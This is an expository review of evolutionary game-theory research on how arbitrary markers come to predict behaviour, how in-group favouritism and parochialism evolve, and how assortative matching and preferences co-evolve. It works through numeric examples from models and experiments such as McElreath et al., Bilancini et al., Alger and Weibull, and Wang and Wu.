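| Everyone in the group | A member earns | A copier that behaves differently earns | Can the group resist? |
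|---|---|---|---|
| Helps in the donation game | 1 | 1.5 | No, cheats take over |
| Shovels in the snowdrift game | 3 | 4 | No, a mix of strategies replaces it |
| Hunts stag | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Has a right-coiled shell | 5 | 1 | Yes |

In the last two games, a copier does best by behaving as the group does, which makes it an ordinary member. Individuals may move freely between such groups, and labels may even pass from one holder to another, but the strategies stay segregated. The labels also help by showing individuals which strategy to expect.

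Groups whose members help each other at a cost need protection beyond the label. In the slime mould, a cell cannot have the label without the behaviour. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, agents that share a label are mostly relatives. Where partnerships last, members can leave a partner that has cheated them, which keeps cheats in the minority but makes the label largely unnecessary.

Whether an outsider has a reason to copy a label depends on the payoffs when types mix. If both sides lose, an outsider does better to show its true type and let others refuse it. If one side gains and the other loses, as when a defector meets a cooperator, the side that gains does better by looking like the other. A label that sorts defectors from cooperators is therefore under constant pressure from copiers.

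## How do groups come to follow different strategies?

A label can keep predicting behaviour when outsiders have no reason to fake it. But something must first link the label to the behaviour, because a hat or an accent has no built-in connection to how people behave. In this section, a type is a group that people can recognise by a marker or a culture, and a strategy is a separate trait that people can change.

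### How an arbitrary marker comes to predict behaviour

People follow different norms about matters such as inheritance and child-rearing, and a newcomer to a village cannot see those norms in advance. *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) models this as a coordination game with two norms, A and B. When two people meet, each earns 1 + δ if they follow the same norm and 1 if they don't. Everyone also has a visible marker, such as a black or white hat. With probability e a person meets a random member of the village, and otherwise meets someone with the same marker. People then copy successful others, usually taking both the norm and the marker.

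The more common norm has an advantage, as the more common coil did among the snails. If a share x of the village follows A, followers of A earn more than followers of B by

δ(2x − 1)[1 − (1 − e)R²].

R is the correlation between hat and norm, so R² is 0 when the two are uncorrelated and 1 when each norm has its own hat. The term (1 − e)R² is the index of assortativity between the two norms. Suppose 60% follow A and δ is 0.5. Followers of A earn 0.1 more than followers of B if hats and norms are uncorrelated, but only 0.04 more if e is 0.25 and R² is 0.8, because followers of B can then find each other.

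Migration creates the link between hats and norms. Suppose that 90% of one village follow norm A and 90% wear black hats, while both figures are 10% in another village of the same size. Suppose also that hat color is unrelated to the norm within each village. If the villages then mix completely, half of the people follow A and half wear black, but 82% either follow A and wear black or follow B and wear white, because most followers of A and most black hats came from the same village.

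With slower migration, the link between hat and norm builds up over several periods. If migrants replace a share m of each village per period, the covariance between hat and norm grows by about m times the product of the villages' differences in norms and in hats. With m = 0.025 and both differences at 0.8, the first period adds 0.025 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.016, compared with a maximum possible covariance of 0.25.

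Imitation strengthens the link between norm and hat. Where A is common, its followers earn more, and people who copy them also pick up the hat that tends to go with A. The other hat spreads in the other village. The villages then differ more, so each migrant strengthens the link further. This can happen even if most people in both villages start with the same hat. In one simulation, A began at 55% in one village and 45% in the other, and black hats began at 80% and 70%. Each village still ended up with its own norm and its own hat.

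Three things can prevent this. If migration is too strong, one norm takes over everywhere. If people often copy their norm from one person and their hat from another, the link between norms and hats dissolves faster than migration can rebuild it. And if people rarely sort by hat, wearing a hat that predicts one's norm brings too little benefit. In the last two cases, the villages can still keep different norms without different hats. McElreath and colleagues found no case in which hats differed permanently but norms did not.

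Marked groups evolved in simulations even when one norm had a higher payoff than the other. They also became more likely as the number of villages rose from two to six, because two villages with random starting conditions often begin with the same norm.

Geography is necessary to create the link between hat and norm, but not always to maintain it. When people sorted perfectly by hat and always copied hat and norm together, the two villages mixed until they were identical, but people with different norms still wore different hats. The norms were completely segregated without separate territories, though chance could still eliminate one of them.

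### Why a taste for one's own marker spreads

Once hats predict norms, people gain on average by preferring partners with the same hat. In the mixed population above, a random partner follows the same norm half the time, while a partner with the same hat does so 70% of the time on average. This raises the average payoff from 1.25 to 1.35 if δ is 0.5. McElreath and colleagues therefore expect selection to lower e and to favour people who acquire norms and markers together. The 18% whose hat misrepresents their norm would do better to meet people at random or change hats, because a same-hatted partner would share their norm only 18% of the time.

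Markers can also become associated with cooperation, but only if something else sustains cooperation. In the donation game with v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, suppose cooperators impose a fine of 1 on anyone who defects against them. A defector among cooperators then earns 0.5 instead of 1.5, while the cooperators earn 1. Cooperation and defection are now both stable, and the payoffs are those of the sculling game. A marker can then show people which rule a stranger follows. But cooperation still depends on the fine, and the marker model does not explain why anyone would bear the cost of imposing it.

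The model predicts that hat and norm will be most strongly correlated where two norms meet. In a simulated ring of ten villages, the correlation was highest at these boundaries and close to zero deep inside each territory, where almost everyone followed the same norm. McElreath and colleagues cite data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya that seem to fit this pattern, but consider the data inadequate as a test.

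### An experiment with triangles and circles

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, examined whether people would give meaning to an arbitrary marker. They divided populations of ten participants into two subpopulations of five. Players chose A or B. In one subpopulation, two players who both chose A earned 41 points each, and two who both chose B earned 21 each. In the other, the payoffs for A and B were reversed. Two players who chose differently earned 1 point each.

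The game lasted 80 periods. In each period, players chose A or B and a shape (triangle or circle) that had no direct effect on payoffs. One random player from each subpopulation then moved to the other, and nobody knew who had moved. Next, players asked for either a partner with the same shape or any partner from their subpopulation, and then played. In a control condition, the experimenters gave everyone a random shape after the move, so shapes could not come to predict choices.

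Players tended either to keep both their choice and their shape or to change both, especially after earning 41 points, the maximum. During the first five periods, shapes predicted choices equally poorly in both conditions. In the condition where players kept the shapes they chose, shapes became better predictors of choices, and in the last five periods 87% of requests were for a partner with the same shape. In the control condition, that figure stayed at about 50%. Players who kept their shapes averaged 27.5 points per period, compared with 20.8 in the control condition. The increase was about a third of the difference between the control average and the maximum.

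In the first experiment, players lost no points by asking for a partner with the same shape, so some might have done it out of habit or because they liked it. Efferson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which players lost 1 point whenever they asked for and got such a partner. In later periods, 55–60% still asked for one when shapes could come to predict choices, but only 15–25% did in two other conditions. In one, players had to keep the shape they chose in the first period, so they could not change it when they changed their behaviour. In the other, A and B both earned 21 points in both subpopulations, and everyone soon settled on A, so shapes could not predict differences in choices.

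The condition with equal payoffs is closest to McElreath and colleagues' basic game, in which neither norm is better. It produced no marked groups, probably because there was so much mixing. One player in five changed subpopulation every period, eight times the rate in the simulation described above, and the model predicts a single norm when mixing is strong. In the main experiment, the two subpopulations kept different norms because their payoffs differed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will use, and help to create, a marker that predicts behaviour, but not that arbitrary differences in norms can survive such frequent mixing.

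### Which games support an in-group bias?

An in-group bias is a tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. Fredrik Jansson (2015) used a mathematical model to compare how this bias evolves among strangers in different games, and described the result in *What situations breed ingroup favouritism?* (Atlas of Science). The bias evolved in games where people want to do the same thing as their partner, above all stag hunts, and in games where they want to do the opposite, but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

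This is because expectations matter in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier stag hunt, with 4 each for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. If people are 80% sure that an in-group partner will hunt stag but only 60% sure that an outsider will, they hunt stag with their own group and catch hares with everyone else. In the donation game, defecting earns c more whether the partner is 80%, 60% or 0% likely to cooperate, so a label that changes only expectations can't make cooperation the better choice. Ethnocentrism does evolve in some models of the prisoner's dilemma, but mostly because neighbours with the same label are relatives. A review, *Evolutionary models of in-group favoritism* (2015), similarly concludes that in theory favouritism does not easily evolve on its own, although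 it can under some conditions.

Games in which partners want to do opposite things favour a division of roles between groups. Jansson's example is the last piece of cake. Members of group X get used to taking it, because members of group Y prefer to avoid a fight. Among themselves, the Xs cannot all take it, so they sometimes offer it to each other and end up more generous to their own group than to the Ys.

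In a snowdrift-game version of this example, Xs always let Ys shovel, and half of each group shovels when two of its members meet. In a mixed pair, the X earns 4 and the Y earns 1, while a meeting within either group earns each member 2 on average. If the groups are the same size, Xs average 3 and Ys average 1.5. Xs favour their own group, but Ys favour the other, since they always shovel for Xs and only half the time for each other. Favouritism towards one's own group is therefore typical only if the group that gains from the division of roles also attracts more imitators.

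### A stag hunt with in-group and out-group partners

If expectations drive the bias, people in a stag hunt should cooperate more with their own group because they expect more cooperation from it. In *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment in Japan. They asked participants to choose between paintings and told them that their choices placed them in a group named after Paul Klee rather than one named after Wassily Kandinsky, but everyone was in the Klee group.

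Each participant then chose between A and B. If both players chose A, each would get 200 yen. A player who chose A alone would get nothing, and a player who chose B would get 100 yen whatever the partner did. A therefore pays more on average if the partner is more than 50% likely to choose it. Participants played once with a Klee partner, once with a Kandinsky partner and once with someone whose group they did not know, and predicted each partner's choice. The analysis covered 287 people.

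| Partner | Chose A | Expected the partner to choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 78% | 81% |
| Unknown group | 71% | 71% |
| Other group | 66% | 67% |

People who expected more from their own group than from the other group were much more likely to favour their own, even after the analysis accounted for how generously they divided money with members of each group. Generosity was not associated with favouritism in the game.

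Participants predicted their partner's choice after making their own, so some may have adjusted the prediction to justify the choice. Imagawa and colleagues therefore do not claim that expectations caused the favouritism. The study supports Jansson's explanation of the bias in stag hunts, but it did not include a prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

In practice, people often favour their own group in prisoner's dilemmas too. Imagawa and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin and Yamagishi (1997) in which participants favoured an in-group partner only if the partner also knew that they shared a group. If only the participant knew, cooperation was not significantly higher than with outsiders. People may therefore treat a prisoner's dilemma within their group as a coordination game, in which cooperating is worthwhile as long as the other person does it too.

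Surprisingly, people cooperated less with members of the other group than with someone whose group they did not know. Jansson's account does not predict this, since knowing that someone is an outsider should leave people as uncertain as not knowing their group. Imagawa and colleagues note that earlier studies have rarely found such a difference and that this one may be due to chance.

### How a loss shared by everyone can change who cooperates

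Groups can also come to follow different strategies in a prisoner's dilemma, if meeting the other group is costly. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu (2018), in *The interplay of cultural intolerance and action-assortativity*, study two cultures that play the donation game. Anyone who meets a member of the other culture loses d, because of a language barrier or hostility, for example. People cannot refuse a partner, and cannot treat partners differently according to their culture. The payoffs are:

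| | Own culture, cooperates | Own culture, defects | Other culture, cooperates | Other culture, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | v − c | −c | v − c − d | −c − d |
| Defector earns | v | 0 | v − d | −d |

Defecting earns c more in every column. Since cooperators and defectors lose the same d, the loss seems irrelevant to the choice between them. It matters because of how people meet. With probability α, a person meets someone who makes the same choice, from either culture, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Random meetings involve the other culture equally often whatever a person does. But in the sorted meetings, a cooperator draws from the cooperators and a defector from the defectors, and one of these pools may contain more people from the person's own culture. For a member of either culture, cooperating earns more than defecting by

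αv − c + αd × (own culture's share of cooperators − own culture's share of defectors).

Without the last term, this is the familiar rule that cooperation spreads if αv > c. The last term adds a benefit for doing what one's own culture does. If everyone in one culture cooperates and everyone in the other defects, anyone who switches strategy would meet the other culture in every sorted encounter.

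Let β be the majority's share of the population. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu prove that only the states listed below are evolutionarily stable. The last column uses v = 1.5, c = 0.5, d = 0.5 and β = 0.6.

| State | Stable if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | α ≤ c/(v + βd) | α up to 0.28 |
| One culture cooperates and the other defects | c/(v + d) ≤ α ≤ c/(v − d) | α from 0.25 to 0.50 |
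| Everyone cooperates | α ≥ c/(v − βd) | α from 0.42 |

Either culture can be the one that cooperates. If d is as large as v, the split state has no upper limit, because no amount of sorting by choice makes it worthwhile to join the other culture's pool.

The majority's share β appears in the conditions for uniform states because the minority is the first to abandon a shared strategy. Suppose everyone cooperates and α is 0.4, which would be enough to sustain cooperation if d were zero. A minority member meets the other culture 60% of the time and loses 0.3 on average as a result, so it earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A rare minority defector meets another defector 40% of the time and earns nothing. Otherwise it earns 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, for an overall average of 0.72, so defection spreads through the minority. Majority members meet the other culture less often, and they earn 0.80 by cooperating and 0.78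 by defecting.

The loss can also create cooperation. At α = 0.3, everyone would defect and earn nothing if d were zero. With d = 0.5, the only stable states are those in which one culture cooperates. If the majority cooperates, the population earns 0.43 on average, despite the loss from mixed encounters. Although nobody chooses a partner by culture, majority members meet their own culture 72% of the time, instead of the 60% expected at random, and minority members 58% instead of 40%.

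When α and d are both large, a split population can do better than one in which everyone cooperates. At α = 0.9 and d = 1, both states are stable. The average payoff is 0.52 under universal cooperation, because nearly half of all meetings are between cultures, and 0.55 in the split where the majority cooperates. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu stress that this does not justify encouraging hatred, which would cause losses far beyond those in the model.

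Three of their extensions show when the result is fragile:

- If one culture loses more than the other, it has more reason to set itself apart. Suppose the majority loses 0.8 and the minority 0.2. At α = 0.25, the only stable split has the majority cooperating. At α = 0.5, the only stable split has it defecting.
- If people also meet their own culture more often by default, with probability q, the effective loss in the conditions shrinks from d to (1 − q)d. Behaviour then matters less as a way of avoiding the other culture.
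- If α falls towards zero when either choice becomes rare, as it does when people choose among partners they happen to meet, universal cooperation is no longer stable, but the split can be.

Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu suggest that if cultures could also spread, the cooperating one would take over. In the example with α = 0.3, this holds only if the majority cooperates. Its members then earn 0.44, while the minority's defectors earn 0.42. If the minority cooperates, its members earn 0.16, while the majority's defectors earn 0.28.

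They also offer the model as an explanation of why some cultural groups in the United States remain economically segregated despite anti-discrimination laws. They present no direct test, and the model allows either group to defect. They cite more relevant evidence from an experiment by Currarini and Mengel (2016). Participants were willing to pay for a better chance of meeting their own group, and when they could do so, their favouritism towards group members shrank or disappeared. This fits a model in which people want to avoid mixed encounters but treat both groups alike when they meet them.

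### When people can help only their own group

Universal cooperation becomes unstable if people can see a partner's group and act on it. In Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri's *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* (2021), people lose nothing by meeting the other group, but each person has a rule for whom to cooperate with, which can be everyone, nobody, only their own group (parochialism) or only the other group. With probability α, people meet someone who follows the same rule, which could happen if the rules lead people to different places. In the paper's example, people who want to cooperate only with Christians go to church, those who want to cooperate only with Muslims go to a mosque, and those who want to cooperate with everyone join a secular charity.

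Parochial people always earn more than people who cooperate with everyone, because they accept help from outsiders without returning it, as carriers of a new tag did in the last section. With α = 0.4, v = 1.5 and c = 0.5 again, a parochial newcomer from a 40% minority earns 1.18 on average, while the people around them, who help everyone, earn 1.

Parochialism beats defecting against everyone only if α is high enough. Once parochialists of a group meet only one another in sorted encounters, their advantage over defectors is α(v − c) − (1 − α)gc, where g is the group's share of the population. It is positive if

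α > gc / (v − (1 − g)c).

(The paper prints the denominator as v + (1 − g)c, but its payoff formulas give the version here.) The threshold is lower for smaller groups because their members have to help in fewer random encounters. In the example, it is 0.17 for the 40% minority and 0.23 for the 60% majority. Between these values, the minority is parochial and the majority cooperates with nobody. Above 0.23, both groups are parochial.

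Both thresholds are below the one third that universal cooperation needs, so conditional rules make some cooperation easier to sustain, but they also limit how much people cooperate. At α = 0.4, majority members cooperate in 76% of their encounters and minority members in 64%, and everyone earns less than the 1 they would earn if all cooperated. The two models by Bilancini and Boncinelli make different assumptions about what people can see and act on. Separating the groups by behaviour requires a loss from mixed encounters if people must treat everyone alike, but sorting by rule is enough if they can discriminate.

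### When people can change groups

Group membership is often flexible. During the 2008 US primaries, supporters of Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton were biased against each other in economic games, but the bias disappeared once the party united for the general election. Fu, Tarnita and colleagues cite this case in *Evolution of in-group favoritism* (2012) and model a population whose members can change groups as well as strategies.

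Everyone belongs to one of M groups and plays a donation game with everyone else. A strategy consists of p, the probability of helping a member of one's own group, and q, the probability of helping a member of another group. People copy both the strategy and the group of successful individuals, so successful groups grow. Occasionally, someone adopts a random strategy or moves to a random group instead.

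Under weak selection, a straight line divides the possible strategies into those that selection favours and those that it opposes. Helping other groups is always at a disadvantage, so q averages below 0.5. If the line slopes upwards, the most favoured strategy is to help one's own group always and others never. If it slopes downwards, the most favoured strategy is never to help. When people rarely experiment with strategies and the population is large, the slope is positive if

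v/c > [ν(ν + 2)² + M(ν² + 3ν + 3)] / [(M − 1)ν(ν + 2)],

where ν is the expected number of random moves between groups in each generation. The benefit must exceed the cost by these factors:

| Number of groups | ν = 0.5 | ν = 3 | ν = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1 | 7.8 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

With few random moves, almost everyone ends up in the same group, where defectors exploit the helpers and there is nowhere else to go. If people move at random too often, groups no longer consist of people who copied the same successful strategy, so a person's group is a poor predictor of their behaviour. The best rate is in between, at about three or four random moves per generation when there are ten groups.

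Fu, Tarnita and colleagues also call a population biased towards the in-group if p is merely higher than q on average. With three or more groups, this can happen at any ratio of benefit to cost if people move often enough. Both averages can then be below 0.5, which means people help their own group less than they would without selection, and other groups even less. If people move too rarely and helping is not advantageous, q can even exceed p, because most encounters then take place within groups and the total cost of helping one's own group is higher.

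Unlike the marked villages, these groups do not settle into lasting differences. A group of helpers attracts members until defectors arise in it, and helpers can start again elsewhere. Experiments with only two groups may also underestimate favouritism, since the required ratio in the table falls as the number of groups grows. Fu, Tarnita and colleagues predict stronger bias in laboratory games with more groups, and among people who grew up in communities with many groups they could belong to.

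## Does a taste for one's own type survive when partner choice itself evolves?

McElreath and colleagues expected selection to favour a taste for partners with one's own marker, but their model treats the amount of sorting as given. Economists study tastes as evolving traits with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. In this approach, preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. In this section, a type is a set of preferences.

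The approach separates utility, which describes what an individual wants, from payoff, which determines how fast its preferences spread. Someone who hates to cheat may earn less in a single encounter than someone who doesn't mind. A preference like this can still spread if others can see it. For example, a person known to reject unfair offers may receive better ones. It can also spread if people who share it meet each other more often than they would by chance. If people meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, selection favours pure selfishness.

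### What if everyone did this?

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, assume that preferences are private and that the index of assortativity, α, is fixed. They find that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality. Write π(x, y) for the payoff from doing x when one's partner does y. An individual with a degree of morality κ chooses x to maximise

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

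The first term is the individual's actual payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner also did x. This corresponds to asking "what if everyone did this?", which Alger and Weibull link to Kant's categorical imperative. The stable degree of morality equals α.

For example, suppose two people work on a joint project. If they put in efforts x and y, each gains x + y, and the first person's effort costs x²/2. A selfish person chooses an effort of 1 whatever the partner does. A person with morality κ chooses 1 + κ:

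| Degree of morality | Effort | Payoff if everyone does the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

Suppose α is 0.4 and everyone puts in 1.4. A rare newcomer meets another newcomer 40% of the time and a resident 60% of the time. A selfish newcomer earns 1.74 and one who puts in 2 earns 1.64, both less than the residents' 1.82. No other effort earns more than 1.82, because a newcomer's average payoff from an effort z is 0.6π(z, 1.4) + 0.4π(z, z), which is what residents with κ = 0.4 maximise. Alger and Weibull (2012), a longer version of the paper, describes this as if moral preferences "preempt mutants".

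In the donation game, someone with κ = α gains αv − c in utility by cooperating, whatever the partner does. They therefore cooperate exactly when α exceeds c/v, which is also the condition for cooperation when strategies evolve directly.

An altruist who adds 0.4 times the partner's payoff to their own would also contribute 1.4 to the joint project. Alger and Weibull argue that morality and altruism lead to very different behaviour in other games, which suggests that morality should win there. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) disputes this. In some games, moral individuals have no equilibrium if everyone must choose a single action. Alger and Weibull define a type as stable if it outperforms newcomers in every equilibrium, so moral individuals count as stable in these games only because there is no equilibrium to check. Akdeniz and colleagues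 tried two ways of letting individuals randomise. In one, altruists outperform moral individuals as soon as their behaviour differs. In the other, every equilibrium among moral individuals is also an equilibrium among altruists.

However, altruists may have additional, worse equilibria. In the earlier stag hunt, a shared stag gives each hunter 4 and a hare gives 3. If α is 0.8 and everyone expects their partner to go after hares, a moral individual hunts stag, because 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 is more than 3. An altruist goes after a hare, because hunting stag alone would give up 3 without helping the partner. A population of altruists can therefore keep hunting hares, and newcomers who always hunt stag would earn 3.2 and invade. So the dispute does not establish that altruism and morality are equally successful.

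### When sorting can evolve too

Alger and Weibull's moral individuals are adapted to one value of α, the degree to which individuals match with their own type. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, argues that genes and culture can both influence α. If α can evolve, Alger and Weibull's main result no longer holds. Behaviour is then unstable if an individual could gain by switching to another strategy, or if another outcome would make everyone better off.

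The joint project shows why both kinds of behaviour are vulnerable. Suppose residents put in 1.4 and earn 1.82. Newcomers who put in 2 and meet only each other earn 2, and newcomers who put in 1 and meet residents at random earn 1 + 1.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, so both can invade. An effort of 2 is also vulnerable once everyone has adopted it, since a selfish newcomer who puts in 1 and meets the residents would earn 2.5 while they earn 2. In this game, no level of effort is both the best reply to itself and the best for everyone.

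The selfish newcomers succeed only if residents accept them as partners. If residents could identify and refuse them, the newcomers would have to work with each other and earn 1.5.

### Deciding on sorting by vote

A population may also settle on a level of sorting collectively. In *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas* (Nax and Rigos 2015), individuals care only about their own payoffs and vote for more or less sorting by strategy. Those whose last payoff was closer to the highest possible payoff than to the lowest tend to vote for more sorting if their partner used the same strategy, and for less if their partner used the other one. Those with low payoffs tend to vote the opposite way. Strategies spread by the replicator dynamics while the votes change the level of sorting, α.

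In the donation game with v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, payoffs range from −0.5 to 1.5, with a midpoint of 0.5. Two cooperators earn 1 each and tend to vote for more sorting, while two defectors earn 0 each and tend to vote for less. These tendencies are equally strong because 1 and 0 are equally far from the midpoint. In a mixed pair, the cooperator votes for more sorting and the defector for less, so their votes cancel out.

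Sorting increases when cooperating pairs outnumber defecting pairs, which happens when more than half of the population cooperates. Cooperators spread when α, the degree of sorting, is above one third. If both conditions hold, cooperation and sorting reinforce each other until everyone cooperates and sorting is complete. If neither holds, the population ends up with only defectors, who meet at random. If only one holds, the result depends partly on how fast α changes compared with the strategies.

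Nax and Rigos prove that for any game in their class, only complete sorting or random matching can be stable. They compare the two by asking how large an influx from a randomly matching population a fully sorted one can absorb. The results depend on two properties of the game:

| | Two cooperators earn more in total than a mixed pair | A mixed pair earns more in total |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting is the best reply to a defector | Prisoner's dilemma: depends on the exact payoffs | Missing hero dilemma: random matching |
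| Cooperating is the best reply to a defector | Underprovision dilemma: complete sorting in most cases | Snowdrift game: complete sorting only if a cooperator with a cooperator earns more than half of what a defector would |

The earlier snowdrift example, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, counts as an underprovision dilemma here because two shovellers earn 6 in total, while a pair with only one shoveller earns 5.

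In a missing hero dilemma, the group does best if one person makes a sacrifice, but nobody wants to be that person. Suppose two cooperators earn 0.2 each, a cooperator paired with a defector earns −0.4 while the defector earns 1, and two defectors earn 0. The midpoint of the mixed pair's payoffs is 0.3, so even two cooperators are dissatisfied and vote for less sorting. The votes of mixed pairs cancel out as before, so α falls whatever the mix of strategies.

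Nax and Rigos attribute the all-or-nothing result to the lack of a cost for maintaining sorting. With such a cost, an intermediate level of sorting might be stable. Everyone in their model faces the same α, so two cooperators who want to pair up cannot do so unless the vote favors sorting.

### Agreements that partners will keep

In Wang and Wu's model, individuals choose their partners, and these choices, rather than an α that is voted on or inherited, determine the amount of sorting. As before, pairings are stable only if partners keep to their agreements and no two individuals would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. For now, everyone can see everyone else's preferences.

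Partners can coordinate before they play, for example by flipping a coin to decide who does what, but they cannot bind themselves to the result. Their agreement must therefore be a correlated equilibrium, in which neither partner, knowing their own assigned action, can gain by doing something else while the other complies. Two players who leave their partners for each other must also reach such an agreement, so they cannot rely on a promise that one of them would break.

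A small group may have no stable set of pairings. If A prefers B, B prefers C and C prefers A, for instance, someone may always be willing to switch partners. Wang and Wu prove that a stable outcome always exists in their model because the population is very large.

To be evolutionarily dominant, a type must still earn at least as much as any competitor at every mix of types, and it must now do so in every stable outcome. This test is more demanding than Alger and Weibull's, which considers only rare newcomers, because a dominant type must also do well when it is rare itself. A type is dominated if some competitor earns at least as much in every stable outcome at every mix, and more in at least one stable outcome at each mix.

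### How parochial types earn 5 and selfish types earn 3

In a game with two actions, x and y, a player who plays x against y earns 2, and the partner earns 8. If both play y, they earn 3 each. No pair of actions produces more than 10 in total, and a player always earns more by playing y than by playing x.

Wang and Wu compare four sets of preferences. Selfish agents value their own payoffs. Efficient agents value the sum of both partners' payoffs. Morally constrained selfish agents value their own payoff, but only if the pair produces the largest possible total, and otherwise they value the outcome at zero. Parochial efficient agents value the sum of both payoffs if their partner has the same preferences, and value every other match at zero. This is how each type values two outcomes of the game:

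| Type | Plays x and earns 2, partner earns 8 | Both play y and earn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 3 |
| Efficient | 10 | 6 |
| Morally constrained selfish | 2 | 0 |
| Parochial efficient, with its own type | 10 | 6 |
| Parochial efficient, with another type | 0 | 0 |

Two parochial efficient agents can flip a coin to decide who plays x and who plays y. The loser plays x and earns 2. The loser could earn 3 by playing y instead, but the pair's total would fall from 10 to 6, so the loser keeps the agreement. Each agent earns 5 on average. Two selfish agents would also gain from this agreement, but whoever had to play x would break it, so both play y and earn 3.

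A selfish agent would like to pair with a parochial one that plays x, because it would then earn 8. But the parochial agent would get no utility from the match and could leave to pair with another parochial agent in the same position. The two types therefore segregate completely. If they reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, parochial agents grow from 1% to half of the population in nine generations.

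The proof that parochial efficient types are dominant in any game has three steps. Let m be the largest total payoff a pair can produce.

1. If some parochial agents had partners of the other type, any two of them could pair up, produce m and be better off. All of them must therefore match with their own type.
2. If some parochial pairs produced less than m, members of those pairs could likewise do better together. All parochial pairs therefore produce m, and the type averages m/2.
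3. The competing type is left to match with itself. Its pairs can't produce more than m, so it averages at most m/2.

The taste for one's own type matters in the first step, and the concern for efficiency matters in the second. An unequal split does not hurt the type, because whatever one partner gives up goes to someone with the same preferences. Hamilton's argument about relatives is similar, although these agents need not be related.

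### Why pure selfishness and pure efficiency can fail

Selfish agents do badly if the best outcome requires someone to act against their own interest. Wang and Wu prove that selfishness is dominant if two selfish agents can keep an agreement that produces m, and dominated if they cannot. Snails with selfish preferences would do well, since both partners want to match coils. In the donation game, two selfish agents would defect and earn 0, while two parochial efficient agents would cooperate and earn 1 each.

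Efficient agents have the opposite weakness, because they do not care who gets the larger share. In the x–y game, an efficient agent is satisfied with playing x for a morally constrained selfish partner who earns 8, and neither gains by leaving. Suppose the two types are equally common and a fifth of each are in such mixed pairs, while everyone else pairs with their own type and flips a coin. The constrained selfish agents then average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6, and the efficient ones average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4.

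When preferences are visible, a taste for one's own type can give an extra advantage only if an efficient outcome involves unequal payoffs. If every efficient outcome splits the total equally, efficient agents are dominant without being parochial. The donation game, the standard model of cooperation, is an example. A mixed pair produces 1 in total and two cooperators produce 2, so an efficient agent would leave a defector for another efficient agent. Efficient agents therefore cooperate with each other and earn as much as parochial ones.

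A compromise between the two, in which agents add some fraction of their partner's payoff to their own, does not solve the problem in general. Whatever the fraction, in some game it is too small to keep them to the best agreement. Morally constrained selfish agents avoid both problems. They get no utility from an inefficient outcome, so they have a reason to keep the efficient agreement, and they insist on their share of the gains. Any two of them can pair up, flip a coin and average m/2, so none has to accept less. The population cannot average more than m/2, so no competing type can do better.

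Visible partner choice favours agents who can get the most out of a partnership without letting their partner take advantage of them. These agents do not care about their partner's type and may end up in mixed pairs, so visible partner choice does not necessarily favour a taste for one's own type.

### When preferences are hidden

Now suppose that agents cannot see each other's preferences. Each agent has a public label, and everyone knows what share of the agents with that label belongs to each type. In Wang and Wu's model, a label stands for everything that others can infer about an agent, including what they learn from whom it pairs with and how it plays, so an agent cannot simply adopt any label it likes.

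Two agents may now want to leave their partners for each other without being sure of each other's type. Wang and Wu count such a switch as a threat to stability only if it is safe, meaning that each agent gains as long as the new partner is the intended type and keeps the agreement, even if agents of the other type with the same label also join in and play however they like.

Some rematches are worthwhile even under the worst-case belief about who accepts. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 3 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 5. Half of the population is efficient, meaning they care about the pair's total payoff, and half is selfish. Everyone has the same label and everyone defects, so each pair's total is 6. If an efficient agent offers to cooperate with another efficient agent, at worst half of those who accept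 are selfish and defect. The expected total is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, which is more than 6, so universal defection is unstable.

Morally constrained selfish agents can end up with the lower payoff when they meet competitors. Consider a game in which the best outcome is for one partner to play x and earn 4 while the other plays y and earns 2. The constrained agents make up 20% of the population. The other 80% are competitors, who care about the total payoff when matched with their own type but always play x against anyone else. Half of the population has label A, including all the constrained agents and some competitors. The other half, all competitors, has label B. When the two labels meet, the agent with label A plays y and earns 2, while the agent with label B plays x and earns 4.

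The constrained agents earn 2, and could average 3 by pairing with each other and flipping a coin. But only 40% of agents with label A are constrained. A competitor would play x whatever the coin showed, so a constrained agent paired with one would value the outcome at 2 when it played y and at 0 when it played x, for an average of 1. A constrained agent's expected value from leaving its current partner is therefore 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it earns now, so it stays. The competitors average 3.25.

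Parochial efficient agents in the same position would leave. Their current partners all belong to the other type, so they get no utility from them. A new partner with label A has a 40% chance of being their own type, which gives an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. If the partner turns out to be a competitor, their utility cannot fall below the zero they already get. They would therefore take a risk that the constrained agents avoid, because they care only about their own type.

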